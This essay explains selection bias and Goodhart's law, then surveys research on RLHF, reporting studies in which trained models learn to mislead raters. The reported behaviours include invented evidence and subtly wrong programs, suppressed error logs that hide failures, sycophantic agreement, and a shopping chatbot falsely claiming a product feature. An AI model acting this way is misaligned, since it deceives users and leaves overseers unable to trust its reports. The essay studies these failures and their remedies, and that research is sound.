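The man in the restaurant is disappointed, but he hasn't chosen badly, because the other restaurant was no better. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) simulated choices among three options to see how disappointment and wrong choices are related. The options' true values are equally spaced, and the errors are again standard normal.

| Distance between the options | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
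|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

When the distance is 1, the chooser is disappointed by 0.54 on average but loses only about 0.3 by not always picking the best option. (The original paper put this disappointment at 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.) If the errors all follow the same bell curve and he knows nothing else about the options, the option that looks best is still his best bet.

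Overestimating the best-looking option leads to bad choices when the alternative is something the chooser knows well. Suppose a diner considers ten restaurants, all worth 0, and the best-looking one seems worth 1.54. He knows that dinner at home is worth 1, so he goes out and ends up 1 worse off. His estimate for the restaurant was 1.54 too high and his estimate for dinner at home was correct, so the errors differed by more than the real gap of 1 between the options, which is the condition for a wrong choice.

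### When one estimate is noisier than another

The best-looking option may also be the wrong pick when the chooser knows more about some options than others. A manager is choosing between two projects. Projects of this kind are worth 0 on average, with a variance of 1, so few are worth more than 2 or less than −2. This is her prior, or what she expects of a project before she looks at it. A rough forecast values the first project at 6, with an error variance of 3. A careful trial values the second at 5, with an error variance of 0.25.

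She should move each estimate towards the prior mean, and move the noisier one further. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the prior has mean m and variance s², and the error has variance t², the corrected estimate is

m + (V̂ − m) × s²/(s² + t²).

The first project's estimate shrinks to 6 × 1/(1 + 3) = 1.5, and the second's to 5 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 4. The second project is the better choice, although it looked worse. If the estimates had been equally noisy, they would have shrunk by the same factor and kept their order.

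Shrinkage also removes the disappointment if the prior is right. The corrected figure is the average value of projects with that estimate, and this holds even for the project she picks.

Removing a bias from estimates can make the choice worse. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, imagine ten options that differ a lot in value and ten that are nearly alike. Estimates for the first ten are too high by 2 on average but otherwise accurate. Estimates for the second ten are too high by only 0.1 on average, but individual errors are typically around 10. The best option is probably in the first group, but the highest estimate is probably in the second. Subtracting each group's average bias lowers the first group's estimates more, so the chooser becomes even more likely to pick from the second group and ends up about 0.4 worse off on average. Shrinkage would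 solve the problem because it divides the second group's estimates by about 100.

The distribution of the errors can matter too. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems in designing artificial agents, describes options whose values follow a standard normal distribution and whose estimates are always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. An estimate of 10.5 then almost certainly means a value of 0.5, and an estimate of −9 almost certainly means a value of 1, so the option that looks far worse is the better choice.

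### Oil leases, highways and investments

In *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971), the petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell reported that oil companies had earned surprisingly little on leases they won at auction in the Gulf of Mexico. They explained that the company that wins a lease is usually the one that most overestimates how much oil is there. Economists call this the winner's curse. Unlike the optimiser's curse, it arises when many bidders estimate the value of the same thing and the one with the highest estimate wins.

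Suppose a lease is worth 100 to any company, and the companies' estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 20. Each company bids 80 percent of its estimate to leave room for profit. With three bidders, the highest estimate averages about 117, so the winner pays about 94 and gains about 6. With ten bidders, the highest estimate averages about 131, so the winner pays about 105 and loses about 5. A company should therefore bid a smaller share of its estimate when it has more rivals, although competition might seem a reason to bid more.

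Low returns on leases don't prove that selection was to blame, since the companies may have been too optimistic about every lease. The same doubt applies to investment projects. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö cite findings that companies' revenue forecasts for capital projects are too high in roughly 80 percent of cases, and that 90 percent of large transport projects cost more than planned. Researchers have usually blamed optimism or deliberate misrepresentation, but selection would produce the same pattern among projects that went ahead.

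To separate the two explanations, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied 5,610 highway contracts that California awarded between 2000 and 2014, usually to the lowest bidder. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion, but the state paid $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion. For 131 of the contracts, the state received only one bid and had nothing to select from, so the typical overrun on these, about 2.7 percent, had to come from bias. Applying that rate to every contract explains 24 percent of the total overrun. In their model, selection accounts for another 67 percent, and 9 percent remains unexplained.

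The shares are uncertain, and the 95 percent confidence interval for bias runs from 0 to 45 percent. The single-bid contracts may also be a poor guide to the rest, because a contractor who expects no rivals has less reason to bid low on purpose and recover the money through later changes to the plan. If competition makes contractors do this more often, some of what looks like selection is misrepresentation. Still, the state could ignore selection only if it were much weaker than the estimate suggests.

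### Goodhart's law

An agent often can't estimate the value of its options directly, so it goes by something that usually accompanies that value, such as a test score. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

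The mildest form of Goodhart's law, which Demski and Garrabrant call regressional, is the optimiser's curse again. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high score also selects for noise. They give the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest players will be better than average, but their play won't be as exceptional as their height.

In the extremal form, choosing an option with a high score puts the chooser in conditions where the measure no longer works as it did. A wind gauge may be accurate up to the speed it was built for and read too low beyond that. An engineer who has learned on ordinary days how much damage goes with each reading will underestimate the damage on the windiest days, and she could not have predicted this error from her earlier data.

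Causal failures happen when acting on the measure changes its connection with the goal. Someone who uses a map of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills may put so many in one place that the windmills slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that if good answers tend to be long because they are informative, an AI system trained on a learned measure of quality may write longer answers without making them more informative.

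The adversarial form involves other people with goals of their own. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of this list, suggests that the regressional form hardly belongs on it, because any imperfect measure has this error. The objection has some merit. A coach who knows only the players' heights should still draft the tallest, whereas a government that pays more for cobras ends up with more of them. But the manager with two projects faced only noise, and she would still have picked the wrong one by choosing the higher number.

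### When extreme errors are common

The harm from noise depends on how common very large errors are. On a bell curve, an error of 6 standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of 3. Under a power law, each doubling of an error's size makes it rarer by the same factor, which may be only 5 or 6. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

Suppose half of all options are worth 1 and half are worth 0. A chooser sees the value of most options correctly, but he overestimates one in a thousand by somewhere between 10 and 1,000, regardless of its true value. If he picks one option at random, it is worth 0.5 on average. If he picks the best-looking of ten, he will probably have overestimated none of them, and his choice is worth about 0.99 on average. But if he picks the best-looking of 10,000, he will have overestimated about ten, and the one with the largest error will look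 best. That option is as likely to be worth 0 as 1, so his choice is worth about 0.5 on average, no better than a random pick.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error. They prove that if the goal and the error both follow bell curves, choosing higher scores keeps improving the goal. They also prove that if the goal has a maximum and the errors follow a power law, the goal improves at first and then falls back to what a random choice would give. During this decline, the goal and the measure are negatively correlated among the top options.

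They also estimate how selective a chooser can be in the power-law case before it backfires. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, being choosier than about the top half can already do harm. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 percent, and picking safely from the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limits are looser when the goal has a heavy tail too. In one of their examples, where the errors have the heavier tail, the harm starts only at about the top one in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure works very well at the extreme, because an enormous score is then more likely to come from an enormous value than from an enormous error.

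When errors are independent, selection in these models is at worst useless. It can be disastrous if the worst options have the largest errors, as when the makers of the worst products buy the most fake reviews. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average 0 at every level of quality but have heavier tails for worse options. As the chooser demands higher scores, the expected value of the chosen option falls without limit.

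El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever he has been shown. The measure used to choose the program underestimates this drift, but its correlation with the user's real satisfaction is 0.8. Of 100,000 candidate programs, the best one scores 56,539 for real satisfaction. The program that looks best scores 61,099 on the measure but only 986 for real satisfaction. They don't claim that this shows what happens in practice, and another simulation might have turned out better. But this one shows that a measure can have what most people would call a strong correlation with real satisfaction and still lead to a bad choice.

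Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. When both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, they find that the correlation between goal and measure among the top options still falls towards 0 while the goal itself keeps improving, a case they call benign. For example, if the goal has a variance of 3 and an independent error has a variance of 1, raising an already high required score by 1 raises the goal's expected value by about 0.75. The correlation disappears only because the top scores are so close together that noise accounts for most of the differences between them, so a chooser who stopped at that point would miss further gains.

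In another example, the errors have a heavy tail and the largest ones occur in options with low true value. Demanding higher scores then drives the true value of the chosen option down to its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. A chooser therefore needs to know which options have the large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

### Can a chooser correct for this?

Shrinkage works well only if the prior is accurate. Under the manager's prior, a trial result as high as 5 would come up about once in 250,000 projects. If she gets one, she should suspect projects vary more than she thought. If their true variance were above 13.5 instead of 1, the first project would be the better choice. She has to judge how much projects vary before she can say which is better, and she can't learn that from two estimates.

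A longer record of similar projects would help. If the estimates of their values have a variance of 4, and the errors in those estimates have a variance of 3, the true values must have a variance of about 1. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis uses this reasoning. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used this method, as did an article on the same problem a year later. But the record is little help in judging a project unlike any before it, and the project that looks most exciting is often of this kind.

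She could also use new information to estimate the winner's value again. This takes time or data, but selection hasn't inflated the new estimate, because it played no part in picking the winner. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) discusses the problem of inflated estimates for computer programs that choose, say, an investment portfolio by how well it would have done in past data. Holding back some of the data for a second test leaves less for making the choice, so the paper proposes a formula that estimates how much selection has inflated the estimate and subtracts that amount. In a test with 40 assets and 100 observations, the formula correctly identified how cautious the portfolio should be. It needs a known cost function and a known rule for choosing, so it is little use to someone picking a restaurant.

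Another remedy is to accept the first option that looks good enough. Suppose all options are worth 0, the errors are standard normal, and a man takes the first option that looks worth at least 1. He will be disappointed by 1.53 on average, about as much as someone who picks the best-looking of ten. Using a threshold still favors overestimated options, because they pass it more easily. But his average disappointment stays at 1.53 however many options there are, while someone who picks the best-looking of a hundred is disappointed by 2.51. When options really differ, he will pass up some better ones. With bell-curve errors, he usually loses more this way than he gains, apart from the effort he saves. The method works well in the example with freak errors, where a man who stops after ten options does far better than one who looks at 10,000.

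Demski and Garrabrant discuss a more exact version, called quantilization. The chooser starts with a set of options that he trusts on the whole, such as 1,000 plans of a familiar kind, and picks at random from those that look best. Suppose he knows that he overestimates these plans by no more than 0.1 on average, or 100 in total. In the worst case, the whole 100 comes from the plan that looks best, so he overestimates by 100 if he picks it. If he picks at random from the top ten, his expected overestimate is at most 10, and from the top hundred it is at most 1. He can work this out without knowing which plans he has misjudged, but he needs to know the 0.1 limit, and Demski and Garrabrant see no obvious way to find it. They also warn that picking from smaller groups will seem to work better and better until it fails, perhaps suddenly.

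Both shrinkage and quantilization require the chooser to know something about his options besides how good they look. This knowledge is least reliable when someone has designed the options to look good to him. A prior based on ordinary projects doesn't apply to a proposal that its author has revised a thousand times to impress the manager, and the proposal doesn't belong in a trusted set of ordinary plans either. Demski and Garrabrant think that human judgement would certainly be untrustworthy under such conditions, and that an artificial judge with exactly our values would have the same problem.

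## What happens when AI systems are trained on human approval?

Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate answers and adjusting the system until it produces answers that would score well. The ratings record how good an answer looked to the rater (V̂), rather than what it is really worth to the person who relies on it (V). The rater is in much the same position as a manager reading a proposal that its author has revised a thousand times to impress her.

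A system trained on human approval can fail its users for different reasons. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to write programs that users approve of. If a program crashes at once, the user is annoyed, and the chatbot has failed at its training objective, which is to gain approval. If a program works on everything the user tries but gives wrong results on other cases, the user approves of it, so the chatbot has met its objective and left him worse off. Or the programs may be flawless and the users may judge them perfectly, but the users are students who needed to learn to program for themselves. In that case the company chose the wrong objective. The second failure is the most troubling, because further training on approval won't remove it and may make it more common.

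### How approval becomes an objective

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model, a program that continues text, until it can follow users' questions.
2. They collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score.
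3. They have the language model write more answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model usually turns choices into scores with a simple formula. If answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the predicted probability that a person prefers a is

1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater chooses either one is 50 percent. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. An answer's truth affects its score only if it affects what the raters choose.

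Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities in this process. The first is correctness, or whatever else the developers really want (V). Experts with unlimited time can usually establish it, but they cost too much to consult on every answer. The second is the ratings that ordinary people give when their time is short (V̂). The third is the reward model's score, which stands in for the ratings because training needs more of them than people could supply. The score estimates V̂, which itself estimates V. Training can therefore go wrong because the score departs from what people would approve of, or because people approve of something that is wrong.

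RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert says that it mainly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to put into numbers, while developers increasingly use automatic checks for tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics.

### When the score departs from the ratings

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when developers optimise too hard for a reward model's score. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores. The large model's score rose at first but later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

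One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that scores highest. The researchers found that the large model's score was then close to d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The number α sets how fast the score climbs at first, and β how soon it turns down. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the formula gives a score of 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, a peak of 1.00 for the best of 150, and only 0.66 for the best of 60,000. The researchers worked out the formula from selections among at most 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the result at 60,000.

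Larger reward models and more labels postponed the decline. The researchers also point out that independent bell-curve noise can't explain the decline by itself, because such noise never makes more selection harmful. Some of the errors must therefore have been more harmful than this kind of noise.

To judge in advance how far they can trust a reward model, developers usually test how often it agrees with people on pairs of answers it hasn't seen. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) examined how informative this test is. They made ten reward models by reversing different fractions of the training labels, then used each in turn as a stand-in for human judgment when testing the other nine. Reward models that scored higher on the test tended to produce better language models. The correlation was about 0.75 when they kept the best of several answers and 0.64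 when they used reinforcement learning. But two reward models with similar test scores could still lead to quite different outcomes.

Neither experiment included any people. They show that a score can diverge from the judgements it was meant to copy, but not whether those judgements were right.

### When people approve of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied this question using human raters and two tasks. In the reading task, the language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two possible answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without time limits had already established the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34.

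The researchers tried two reward models for reading. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to any question they like. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

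They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Raters had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, could run the programs on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

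| | Reading, reward from similar judgements | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters passed, before and after | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the raters weren't just facing harder questions. In the first column, they ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing.

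The raters still made an effort after the model was trained. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, 558 seconds against 540. Before training, the model often began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other, or invented evidence unrelated to the question. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible, such as a quotation full of economic statistics. Its programs became harder to read, so the students rating them had to rely on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8 percent of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3 percent, and had an error that was easy to spot.

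Nobody had asked the model to mislead people. Developers could train a chatbot the same way without meaning to mislead anyone, and they might not notice the result, because they too would be judging the answers by how they looked. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness instead of human approval, it got more answers right, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. That comparison is the best evidence that the reward was at fault rather than the training method.

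The experiment was limited to models with 7 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024, and to two tasks chosen because their answers were already known. Raters would have caught more errors if they had been given an hour for each question instead of three minutes. But three minutes is a reasonable test, since companies often collect ratings from people who spend about a minute on an answer.

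### What the raters can't see

Even skilled raters can misjudge an AI system that searches the web or runs commands on a computer, because they see only part of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does in that situation.

In one of their examples, an assistant has to install software and the user sees only a log. The following figures are simpler than theirs. Each attempt succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 6 to the user. A failure is worth −4 if the log shows the error and −5 if the assistant suppresses it, because the user finds out later. On average, reporting errors is therefore worth 1 to the user and suppressing them 0.5.

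An empty log could mean that the assistant hid a failure, or that it never tried to install the software, an outcome worth 0. If the user thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure, he values an empty log at −0.5. Suppressing errors then looks worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 2.75 to him, while reporting them looks worth 1. He will give higher ratings to an assistant that hides its failures, and RLHF will make hiding more common. To prevent this, he would have to think the chance of a hidden failure was above 80 percent when he saw an empty log.

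Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which doesn't require the assistant to have any intentions. They also describe an opposite fault, overjustification, in which the system gives up too much to make its good work visible. For example, a doctoral student might spend a whole hour-long meeting explaining last week's work to her adviser when fifteen minutes would have been enough. He ends up well informed, but they have no time to discuss what to do next.

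They prove that RLHF must produce at least one of these faults whenever the behaviour that looks best to the raters is not truly the best and the truly best behaviour does not look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations for the rater. The behaviour that RLHF selects has a higher V̂ and a lower V than the truly best behaviour, so its average estimation error, V̂ − V, must be larger. That error is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so it can be larger only if raters overestimate the system more (deceptive inflation) or underestimate it less (overjustification).

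A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaved, and reasoned perfectly, would not be fooled, because he would know what an empty log usually meant. Developers might therefore try to correct for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations, and it produced the best behaviour in three. But the method requires knowing exactly what the rater believes when he sees each log, and even then developers sometimes can't infer what he really values from his choices.

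### Agreement and flattery

An answer can also look good because it agrees with the person reading it. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it gives less accurate answers in order to agree with users or flatter them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how raters' slight preference for such answers can become a strong tendency in a chatbot.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and before RLHF the chatbot agrees with him 20 percent of the time and corrects him otherwise. Raters prefer agreement 73 percent of the time, so an agreeing answer scores 1 more than a correcting one. In the idealised form of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its score and β is how strongly the developers optimise for the score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With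 the same rater preference, the chatbot agrees 40 percent of the time if β is 1, 83 percent if β is 3, and 97 percent if β is 5.

Training can make a behavior more common even when its average score is lower than the alternative's. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers correct the user, and these all score 1. The other half agree with the user. Nine in ten of these score 0, but one in ten is charming enough to score 5, so agreement averages 0.5. Weak training, with β at 0.2, slightly reduces agreement, from 50 to 49 percent of answers. Stronger training, with β at 1, raises it to 85 percent because it gives much more weight to the few charming answers. A developer who tried weak training first would conclude that the raters' scores were preventing the chatbot from flattering users.

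To find out how often real reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong answer the user thought might be right. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the rest.

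Raters may reward agreement because they find it kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief. They may also share the belief, in which case a correction looks wrong to them. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but an incident at OpenAI is consistent with it.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. The following month, in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but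 users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it. The update included other changes too, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

Developers also report tests of their own models in documents called system cards. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats these documents as good evidence of which tests a developer says it ran, but weak evidence of how one company's model compares with another's. Companies use different tests and judges. Results on sycophancy are especially hard to compare because they vary with how the tester sets up the task.

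### Do people prefer the less accurate assistant?

When researchers ask people what they want from AI, truthfulness is among the most common answers. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied what people approve of when they use AI. They set up four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, the "soft" sycophantic version to be supportive and disagree only gently, and the "hard" sycophantic version to agree with users even when the facts contradicted them. The baseline version had none of these instructions.

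All four models scored 53 or 54 percent on a test of general knowledge, but they differed when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The researchers also described each dispute twice, once from each side, and counted how often a model told both parties that they weren't in the wrong.

| Version | Correct after repeated pressure | Cleared both sides of a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% |
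| Baseline | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% |

Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. They rated the versions on a five-point scale. After statistical adjustment, the objective version scored 0.78 lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline. Training the model further on these ratings would therefore make it less like the version that best withstood pressure. However, there is little sign in the ratings that people would reward more flattery than the baseline already offers.

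This doesn't show that people knowingly prefer false answers. The policy questions had no agreed answers, and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on different questions. Their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed with them. If so, a more tactful version might earn approval without losing accuracy.

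The effects on what people thought were small. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37 percent of discussions, with no clear difference between the versions. They lost some confidence in their view in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6 percent with the baseline, though the evidence for a difference across all four versions was borderline. Losing confidence may be good for someone who was too sure, but it is rarely pleasant, and it may be one reason for the lower ratings.

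### Use as a sign of benefit

Companies also learn from what people do, such as whether they keep coming back to a chatbot. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about treating repeated use as evidence that a chatbot helps people. Its three studies, with 2,691 participants, examined simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist.

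People expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds a task on average. It saved them 7.5 seconds, which is small enough to be due to chance. On the easier tasks, they were slower with the chatbot, taking 70.2 seconds compared with 60.2 without it. They predicted their speed without the chatbot quite well but misjudged their speed with it, perhaps because they overlooked the time it takes to write a request and read the reply.

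Experience with the chatbot didn't correct the mistake. Participants who had to use it for two tasks chose it for 44.5 percent of later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for participants who had worked alone, and they were more inclined to believe that it saved time. But people who worked with the chatbot also reported less mental effort, 1.74 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale, and some may think that is worth an extra ten seconds. The results come from tasks that take a few minutes at most, so they provide little evidence about longer work.

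Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that people see online, raise the same problem with clicks in place of ratings. A platform tracks what users click on and how long they stay, then shows them more of whatever keeps them there. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that this can harm users even if the platform wants only to make them happy. In their model, a user has impulsive preferences, which respond to whatever is on the screen, and forward-looking preferences, which determine whether the user considers the visit worthwhile.

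Engagement can rise while a user becomes worse off, as a simplified example shows. A man opens an app to read messages from friends, which are worth 12 units to him. He then starts watching short clips, and each one leaves him 0.5 units worse off because the lost time outweighs the pleasure. If each clip has a 90 percent chance of tempting him to watch another, he watches 10 on average and ends up 12 − 5 = 7 units better off. The platform finds more tempting clips and raises the chance to 95 percent. He now watches 20 on average and is only 2 units better off, but the platform sees that his viewing has doubled. At 96 percent, he watches 25 on average and ends up 0.5 units worse off than if he hadn't opened the app. When he realises this, he deletes the app, and his viewing drops to zero after rising with every change.

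Like Locke's drunkard, the user makes his resolution when the temptation is out of reach, but the platform learns mostly from what he does when it is within reach. More engagement would have been a good sign if the platform had raised it by finding better clips, so whether engagement goes together with the user's good depends on what the platform has to offer.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared ranking posts by engagement with ranking them by what users say they want. In early 2023 they showed Twitter users posts chosen by the site's algorithm and the most recent posts from accounts they followed, and asked for their reactions to each. The algorithm's selection included more posts that expressed anger or attacked the other political side. Users slightly preferred this selection overall, but not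 its political posts, which they said made them feel worse about their political opponents. Ranking posts by stated preference reduced the anger, but it may also have shown people more posts from their own side. Like engagement, what people say they want can differ from what is good for them.

### When approval is a good guide

Raters are often right. Lambert gives the example of a large language model, not yet trained on human approval, that was asked to complete "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly named George W. Bush, then continued with text about other politicians, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. A model trained with RLHF and other methods answered in two clear sentences. Any rater could see that the second reply was more useful, and a reward model trained on such choices would steer a language model toward better answers. The reward models that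 Shapira and colleagues tested favoured the correct answer on most questions, even when a user pressed for the wrong one.

Sometimes a gap between approval and accuracy does no measurable harm. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people write emails, get feedback from one of the four versions, and revise. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on an automatic grader's five-point scale, and their final quality didn't depend on which version had given the feedback. These were short complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, and even a flattering version can point out a missing detail. On a harder task, the writer might have needed to hear that the whole approach was wrong.

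To know whether approval tracks benefit, developers therefore have to measure both for each task, and measure them again after training, because training changes the answers that people judge. In the programming experiment, the students misjudged 31.3 percent of programs before RLHF and 45.7 percent after it, so a developer who relied on the first figure would have badly underestimated the later error rate.

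Such measurements also need a record of what was really good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues could use official tests and the judgments of readers with unlimited time, but no such record exists for advice about whether a user should leave his job or confront his brother. The user clicks thumbs-up within a minute of reading that advice, but its consequences may take months to appear.

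## How can an AI system's objective follow real outcomes?

A user who rates advice a minute after reading it is rating his forecast of what will happen if he follows it. Developers would learn more by asking him once he knew the outcome, but they can't easily wait months for each rating, and it would be wrong to let bad advice harm people just to collect their ratings. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the consequences and showing them to the rater before he gives his rating.

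### Rating advice in hindsight

Liang and colleagues define the foresight value as how well the user, at the end of a conversation, expects things to go if he takes the chatbot's advice. The hindsight value comes from a separate model of the world, which predicts the consequences of whatever the user decides to do but doesn't take the chatbot's claims into account. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value, because the simulated television still lacks the feature. Foresight ratings therefore measure V̂, while hindsight ratings depend on an estimate of V that the chatbot can't inflate through its claims.

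Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can help, because the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the user's expectations. This seems right about exaggeration, but a chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulation overrates, for the same reason that the best-looking of many options tends to disappoint.

The main test used a chatbot that advises shoppers. Each shopper chooses among three products of the same kind, has one firm requirement, and often wants to pay as little as possible. Only the chatbot can see a table of the products' features. The shopper's true utility is −1 if he buys a product that fails the requirement and 0 if he buys nothing. If he buys a suitable product, his utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price he paid.

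In one case, the shopper needed a television with 8K resolution. Televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) had it, but the table didn't give the resolution of B ($1,010). Buying C is worth 1, buying A about 0.77 (1,438/1,860), and buying B −1 if it isn't 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that B was 8K, and the shopper bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

A larger language model played the shoppers during training. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and judged which shop had served it better. In the hindsight version, it learned whether its purchase met the requirement before judging the shops. With immediate feedback, the shoppers' satisfaction rose throughout training while their true utility fell. Under one common training method, satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and true utility at −0.71, so the shoppers would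 have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was +0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. The participants rated the service, learned whether what they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could keep the product or return it, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
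|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

The trained models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and both the raters and the outcomes in training were simulated. The simulated rater agreed with the majority of people in every scenario the researchers checked, but they checked only ten. The participants also weren't spending their own money. A more basic limit is that some outcomes are harder to simulate than whether a television is 8K, which a table of facts can settle. To simulate what happens to someone who leaves his job, the model would have to predict how he will feel about it, which people find hard to do even for themselves.

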